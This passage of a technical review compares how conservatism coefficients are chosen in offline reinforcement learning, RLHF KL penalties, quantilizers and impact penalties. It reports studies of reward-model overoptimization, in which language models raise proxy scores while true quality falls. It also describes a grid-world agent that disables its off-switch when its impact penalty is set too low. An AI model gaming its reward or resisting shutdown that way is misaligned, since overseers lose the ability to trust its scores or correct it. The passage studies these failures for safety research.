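| Best candidate in hindsight, no fine-tuning | 79.0 | 75.3 |

Splitting the smaller budget equally among the candidates raised the score by 47.5 points over the offline choice. Each candidate got 10,000 transitions, or at least ten episodes, which was enough to find a policy almost as good as the best available. Spending the same budget on fine-tuning the offline choice added only 5.7 points. On Walker2d's medium-expert data, fine-tuning reduced the offline choice's score from 22.7 to 6.1, although another candidate scored 100 without fine-tuning.

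Choosing a single coefficient offline may sacrifice much less performance. Here, the offline estimates were used to compare policies from four algorithms. In Jeong and colleagues' test, where only the conservatism coefficient varied, fitted Q-evaluation identified the best value on four of six datasets.

*Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) extended the experiments to 23 datasets, including maze and robot-arm tasks. It replaced the time-series model with a straight line fitted to each policy's latest evaluations and stopped using offline estimates. Each round used 4,000 transitions for fine-tuning and 1,000 for evaluation.

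| How the user chooses | 750,000 transitions | 1,000,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Random candidate, no fine-tuning | 16.4 | 16.3 |
| Best candidate in hindsight, no fine-tuning | 28.9 | 28.6 |
| Fine-tune one random candidate | 63.2 | 64.3 |
| Fine-tune all candidates equally | 60.8 | 63.1 |
| Active choice and fine-tuning | 76.6 | 82.3 |

Fine-tuning helped far more here than in the earlier experiments, partly because the budget was larger. The offline policies also seem to have been unusually weak. On Hopper's expert data, the best of the 16 policies scored 0.1 out of 100, although Jackson and colleagues found that plain behavior cloning did very well on similar data.

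The active method performed poorly on Swimmer and Ant, where policies could go a long time without improving, so it could use up the whole budget before finding one that improved. With the smaller budget, fine-tuning one random candidate scored higher than the active method on some datasets, such as Hopper's medium data (55.4 against 45.7).

Neither study varied the conservatism coefficient. Both used the d3rlpy library's default settings, which Omi and colleagues found to be a weak baseline, for offline training and fine-tuning alike. A constraint that suits a fixed log may be too strict once the policy can collect its own data, so a user with a budget this large might gain from loosening the constraint during fine-tuning.

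### Adjusting the coefficient after training

Training a separate policy for each coefficient requires the user to choose the candidate values in advance. *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduces LION, which avoids this by training a single policy and letting the user adjust afterwards how close it stays to the policy that collected the data.

In the earlier one-step task with TD3+BC, raising the weight λ on the critic's value moved the policy's action from the logged average, (2, 2), towards the best action, (0, 0). An adjustable policy would take λ as an input and learn the action for each value. An operator could start at λ = 0, which copies the average logged action, then try 0.25, which gives (1.6, 1.6), and keep raising λ while results improve.

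This makes each change small, but the operator still needs real trials to know when to stop. The effects of small changes are also hard to measure. If returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 20, it takes about 128 episodes at each setting before a difference of 5 points is twice its standard error. If performance collapses suddenly beyond some value, the operator may discover this only by going past it.

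*User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* argues that LION's smooth changes in behaviour should help users find a better trade-off at lower risk. It says logs from several human operators are difficult to handle, presumably because there is no single original policy to stay close to. Moving smoothly between very different behaviours is also hard. Combining the approach with a learned critic would probably require more stable training.

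### Trying out settings in a learned model

Users without a simulator can train a model of the system on the logged data and test settings in it. Coblin and colleagues call this a calibration model, and it only has to rank the settings correctly. They use it to choose settings for agents that will keep learning after deployment, so each test runs the whole learning process inside the model.

Their agent at the water treatment plant in Drayton Valley, Canada, predicted future sensor readings and took no actions. They tuned its learning rate. For the first test, they built the models from a week of data, about 350,000 transitions, and checked the choices on later recordings.

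The most successful models were nearest-neighbour models, which predicted the next reading from the three most similar moments in the log and generally ranked the learning rates correctly. Neural networks tended to drift away from realistic readings within 50 to 100 steps, and each test run lasted 30,000 steps. To be cautious, the researchers built five versions of each nearest-neighbour model, leaving out a different fifth of the log each time, and judged every learning rate by its worst rank across the five.

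The models were less useful when conditions at the plant changed. The smallest learning rates worked well just after the training period but got worse in later months, when the agent had more to relearn. In the model, much the same range of learning rates did best throughout. Starting the model's runs from situations typical of the later period hardly helped.

Choosing a conservatism coefficient this way would be harder, because the model would also have to predict what actions do. A nearest-neighbour model stays realistic by reusing logged outcomes, but this could hide the danger the coefficient is meant to control. In the first section's example, if the model treated the logged action "slow" as the nearest match for the unlogged "fast", it would predict the same outcome for both, so a reckless policy would look as good as a safe one.

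An agent that keeps learning can also recover from a poor initial setting, so good results with calibration models wouldn't show that they can choose a coefficient for a policy that will never be updated.

### When even a few trials are too many

The expected best return reflects only the return of the policy the user keeps. A hospital that tries four treatment policies and keeps the best has still treated patients with the other three. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov acknowledge that their measure has limited use where a bad trial can do serious harm, as in healthcare or autonomous driving.

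Konyushkova and colleagues assume that a safety controller built into the hardware will stop a dangerous policy. The low return from the interrupted episode then makes the method less likely to try that policy again. The assumption is reasonable for a robot arm with an emergency stop, but no equivalent device can undo a wrong dose. Safety concerns also limited direct experiments at the water treatment plant.

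Even if trials are ethical, a few may not be informative. Tang and colleagues estimated sepsis survival rates of 91.6% for the learned policy and 90.3% for the clinicians. If those rates were correct, a conventional trial would need more than 7,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing two neighbouring coefficients could take many more patients. The smaller budget in the first fine-tuning study, 160,000 transitions, would take about 12,000 sepsis patients at 13 treatment decisions each.

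## Conservatism settings outside offline reinforcement learning

Several methods outside offline reinforcement learning also use a number to set how closely a system keeps to familiar behaviour. Developers of language models penalise a fine-tuned model for diverging from the original model. A quantilizer, a design from AI safety research, picks at random from the best few per cent of the actions that a trusted source might take. An impact penalty discourages an agent from changing what it can achieve later. These settings guard against partly different errors from the offline coefficients, so the earlier findings may not all apply.

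### The KL penalty on a fine-tuned language model

Developers often fine-tune a language model on human judgements. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from these comparisons to score any response. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses that score highly. Because the reward model makes mistakes, training also penalises the language model for departing from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the objective as the average of

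r(x, y) − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)),

where x is a prompt, y is a response, r is the reward model's score and π_ref is the reference model. Here β is the conservatism coefficient, a penalty weight, and a larger β is stricter. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). This is the formula from the earlier two-action example, with the reference model in place of the behaviour policy. The reason for the penalty is also similar. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), it keeps the policy near the region where the reward model learned its scores.

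Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training goes too far. Human judgements are expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people and trained smaller proxy models on its comparisons. As a language model learned to score highly on a proxy, its gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score roughly followed

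d · (A − B · log d),

which peaks at d = exp(A/B − 1). The constants A and B can vary with the size of the reward model and the amount of comparison data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 as the judge.

Gao and colleagues found that varying β didn't change the gold score at a given distance from the initial model. A larger β made the score level off sooner, much as stopping early would. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to other hyperparameters. If it holds, the best β depends on the length of training, since a short run may need no penalty.

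Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a model should move when its reward model has learned from M comparisons. They replace the weight β with a budget K, the largest KL divergence allowed. In a simplified setting with normally distributed rewards, they prove that the average gain can't exceed about

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(pM))),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. They therefore recommend a K of about log(pM). In their experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. A law of this form fitted the results with an R² of 97% to 99%.

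Under this rule, the KL divergence budget rises by 2.3 when the number of comparisons grows tenfold. If a prompt's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a weight of β leads to a divergence of σ² / (2β²). With p at 1, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons therefore raises the budget from 8.0 to 12.6 and lowers the matching β by only 20%. Under the theorem for conservative Q-learning, the same increase in data would divide α by ten.

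The rule contains an unknown constant, as the offline theorems do. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylised measure of how well comparisons generalise across prompts. A p of 0.01 would reduce both budgets by 4.6.

Recent papers set β in quite different ways:

- *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses a weight of 10 for every method in one comparison. It notes that any non-zero penalty forces a trade-off between the average return and the probability of bad outputs.
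- *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varies the weight on two datasets and plots the reward model's score on held-out data against the KL divergence. This shows how much score each unit of divergence buys, but a reward model can't reveal where its own scores stop matching people's preferences.
- *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides β by i in the i-th round of training. This schedule did notably better than a fixed β, but worse than keeping β fixed and making the latest policy the new reference model after each round.
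- Some developers drop the penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two large training efforts from 2025 that succeeded without one. In one of them, the rewards came from fixed rules instead of a learned model.

In theory, the schedule and the resets lead to the same policy. After i resets, each with weight β, the best policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(i · r / β), which is also the best policy for the original reference with weight β/i. But in practice the results differed, so the path training takes can matter as well as the coefficient.

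### The fraction that a quantilizer keeps

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer as a safer alternative to always choosing the highest-scoring action. It needs a base distribution π₀, such as the actions a person might take, and a fraction q. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top share q of the base distribution and picks from that share at random:

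π(a) = π₀(a) / q for actions in the top share, and 0 for all others.

A quantilizer copies the base distribution at q = 1 and becomes an ordinary maximiser as q approaches zero, so a smaller q is less conservative. With a language model as the base, a user could approximate q = 0.1 by drawing 100 responses, ranking them with a reward model and picking one of the top ten at random.

Choosing from the top fraction q of the base distribution makes no action more than 1/q times as probable as it was under that distribution. The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the base distribution's, even if nobody knows which actions are costly. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the expected cost is at most ten times the base distribution's when choosing from the top 10%, and at most a hundred times when choosing from the top 1%.

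A KL penalty sets no such limit on individual actions. Suppose a reference model writes a disastrous response once in a million times. A policy that writes it 1% of the time and is otherwise unchanged has a KL divergence of only about 0.08. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a larger divergence, 2.3, but writes the disastrous response at most once in 100,000 times.

*Explained simply quantilizers* treats q as a matter of risk tolerance, and the bound lets the user calculate the smallest acceptable q. If the trusted actions cause an average of $2 of damage per decision and the user can accept an average of $40, q must be at least 0.05. The user can calculate this by observing only the trusted source, without observing the new policy. None of the offline coefficients in the earlier sections had a rule this easy to use.

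Rare disasters are harder to handle. If 3,000 trusted actions have caused none, the rate could still be about one in 1,000 at 95% confidence, and at q = 0.01 the bound would allow a disaster in 10% of decisions. The bound also limits only harm. As with the theorem for conservative Q-learning, every stricter setting satisfies it, so it doesn't identify the best one.

An invented example shows where the best q might lie. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 over the base distribution and match the true values, except that the highest scores belong to a few harmful actions. If these actions lower the base distribution's expected value by c points per decision, the quantilizer's expected value is 100 − 50q − c/q.

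| Average harm under the base distribution | q = 1 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.5 | 49.5 | 90.0 | 49.5 |
| c = 0.005 | 50.0 | 95.0 | 99.0 |

The best q is √(c/50), which is 0.1 in the first row and 0.01 in the second. At c = 0.5, choosing from the top 1% is no better than copying the trusted source.

MIRI's summary names two weaknesses that no choice of q removes. The result depends heavily on the base distribution, and quantilizers behave poorly over repeated decisions. If a quantilizer makes five independent decisions at q = 0.1, a harmful sequence of five actions can become 100,000 times as probable as under the base distribution. To limit that factor to ten, each decision would need a q of 0.63, which leaves little room for improvement.

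### The weight on an impact penalty

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and train a critic Q_i for each. The agent then receives

R(s, a) − λ · (sum over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|) / (sum over i of Q_i(s, ∅)),

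where R is the task's reward and ∅ means doing nothing. The conservatism coefficient is λ, and a larger λ is stricter. Breaking a machine changes the value of every goal that involves the machine, so it incurs a large penalty even if R ignores machines.

The researchers tested the method in five small grid worlds, with a default λ of 0.67. In most of them, the agent earned a visible reward of 1 for reaching a goal. If it caused a particular side effect on the way, such as pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner, they subtracted 2 from its final score. The agent never saw this deduction, so they could use the score to check each λ against what they wanted the agent to do.

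In the crate world, small values of λ let the side effect return. With λ above 1, the agent never reached a goal in any of the worlds. Reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty fraction is exactly 1 and the net reward is 1 − λ.

Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does its task. This is sensible where inaction is safe, because a user can see an agent standing still but may not notice a side effect. But the method can fail when the agent should not complete its task. In one world, the agent can reach the goal only by disabling its off-switch, and the correct behaviour is to accept being switched off. The version of AUP without a planning model left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, so a user who lowered λ until the agent reached the goal would stop at a setting where it disables the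 switch. A version that planned nine steps ahead behaved correctly in all five worlds at λ = 0.67, which tuning λ alone could not achieve.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a game with large, randomly generated levels full of cell patterns. The agent had to create or remove certain cells. The hidden check measured how much the agent disturbed green cells, which were not part of its reward. The researchers raised λ gradually during training, from 0.001 to a final value, because an agent that faces a heavy penalty too early learns to do nothing.

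The sweep covered final penalty weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5. Compared with an agent with no penalty, the agent trained at the default of 0.1 earned 98% of the reward and caused just over half the side effects. At 0.5 the agent was more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving entirely. The sweep included no weights between 0 and 0.1, so a smaller weight might have done as well.

The researchers tuned their hyperparameters on one task and used the same values on all four. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

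| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy levels (used for tuning) | Higher | 28% |
| Create cells, with random cell generators | 111% | 39% |
| Create cells, more green cells to avoid | Lower | 63% |
| Remove cells | About equal | About 75% |

The penalty reduced side effects on every task, but by much less on the last two. Some of the difference may come from the random levels used. On the tuning task, the same λ left 28% of the side effects in the main experiment and just over half in the sweep, which used different levels.

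### Which findings carry over

In the table, "evidence" means an experiment or proof supports the finding for that coefficient. "Analogy" means the same reasoning seems to apply but rests only on a calculation or an argument.

| Finding from offline methods | KL penalty | Quantilizer fraction | Impact-penalty weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best value is intermediate and moves with the data | Evidence, with exceptions | Analogy | Evidence, but it moves with the task |
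| A raw weight depends on the reward scale | Evidence | Fails | Evidence |
| A threshold moves the choice | Evidence | Analogy | Evidence |
| The evaluator is least reliable at the loosest settings | Evidence | Analogy | Analogy |
| Defaults transfer only in part | Limited evidence | Untested | Evidence |

For language models, the best setting is an intermediate distance from the starting model, and β is only one way to control that distance. The amount of comparison data also matters. With the size of the reward model fixed, Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward model was hardly better than chance, so no β could have helped much. The runs without a penalty are exceptions. A language model may need little constraint when fixed rules can score any response correctly, much as offline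 methods need little when the log covers nearly every action.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) doesn't use a logged dataset, so its coefficient, λ, can't depend on one as coefficients in offline reinforcement learning do. An agent without a planning model needed a λ above 1 in the off-switch world and below 1 in the worlds with an ordinary goal.

**Reward scale.** Multiplying all rewards by 100 has the same effect on the language-model objective as dividing β by 100, so β values from different papers can be compared only if their reward models' scores have a similar spread. For AUP, Turner and colleagues prove that if the task's reward is multiplied by c, λ must also be multiplied by c to leave the best policy unchanged. Their denominator removes the scale of the auxiliary rewards but not of the task's reward. The SafeLife version has no such denominator, so its default λ of 0.1 isn't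 comparable with the earlier 0.67.

The finding does not hold for quantilizers, which use only the order of the scores. Changing the scores without changing their order does not affect a quantilizer's choices.

A KL budget has an advantage over β because it doesn't depend on the reward scale. Gao and colleagues found that gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, so the budget carried over between those sizes. It did not transfer between training methods, because reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence for a similar amount of optimisation than best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. A user still has to choose the budget, and the rule of Aouad and colleagues leaves p unknown.

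A quantilizer's fraction is also a threshold. Its bound lets the user set the fraction from an acceptable level of harm, but the user must still choose that level. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* places quantilizers and KL penalties in one family of methods, each of which maximises a score minus a weighted distance from a base distribution. The quantilizer's fraction then depends on the weight, the base distribution and the scores, so a fixed weight would give different fractions on different tasks. For impact penalties, Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, object that AUP offers no principled way to select λ. They adjust a similar weight from observed losses, but the user must still choose a target loss rate.

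**Unreliable evaluators.** Paine and colleagues found the largest evaluation errors for the policies with no constraint. Similarly, in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score fell. Random noise in the proxy can't fully explain the fall, because Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gold score always rises with the proxy's, only more slowly. The fall implies a different kind of error, such as a feature that the proxy rewards and the gold model doesn't. The bound from Aouad and colleagues doesn't predict a fall either, since it merely levels off once K exceeds log(pM).

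At the same KL divergence, runs with a penalty had higher proxy scores than runs without one, but no higher gold scores. A user who compared values of β by proxy score could therefore mistake the higher scores for a real improvement.

In the AUP experiments, the visible reward was exact but omitted the side effect. In the crate world, an agent with no penalty earned a visible reward of 1 and a true score of −1, while an agent with a λ of 0.67 earned 1 on both. A user could rule out a λ above 1 from the visible reward but could not distinguish 0.67 from zero, so they would have no warning when λ was too low, even though nothing had been estimated badly.

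**Defaults.** *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* reused hyperparameters that earlier work had tuned for another algorithm, PPO, and reached similar final rewards. The tasks stayed the same, which makes this an easier test than transfer to a new task. The SafeLife experiment by Turner and colleagues is closer to the test by Omi and colleagues, in which transferred defaults achieved about half the gain from full tuning. However, Turner and colleagues did not tune λ separately on the other three tasks, so the loss from using the default is unknown.

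### Judging samples, and rewards that are wrong

A developer can sample a language model and judge its responses before anyone relies on them. To choose among five values of β, raters can compare responses from the five resulting models. If one model's true win rate against another is 55%, about 800 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A hospital would need thousands of patients to tell two treatment policies apart. Selecting β is therefore much closer to ordinary model selection than selecting an offline coefficient is. But 800 comparisons would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 responses, and raters may share some of the reward model's biases.

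Offline methods usually take the reward as known and guard against errors in the critic's estimates of future value. More data on an unfamiliar action, or a real trial of it, would correct such an error. The other three coefficients also guard against a reward that is wrong. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that a stronger KL penalty still leaves the policy maximising the wrong objective, only over a smaller set of policies, and recommends correcting the reward instead.

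A few real runs help an offline user because each return measures what the user wants. If the reward is wrong, more runs scored by the same reward will repeat the mistake, and someone has to judge the results by another standard. The AUP experiments had such a standard because the designers of each test world had decided in advance what counted as a side effect. A factory owner who could list every side effect to avoid would put them in the reward and need an impact penalty much less.
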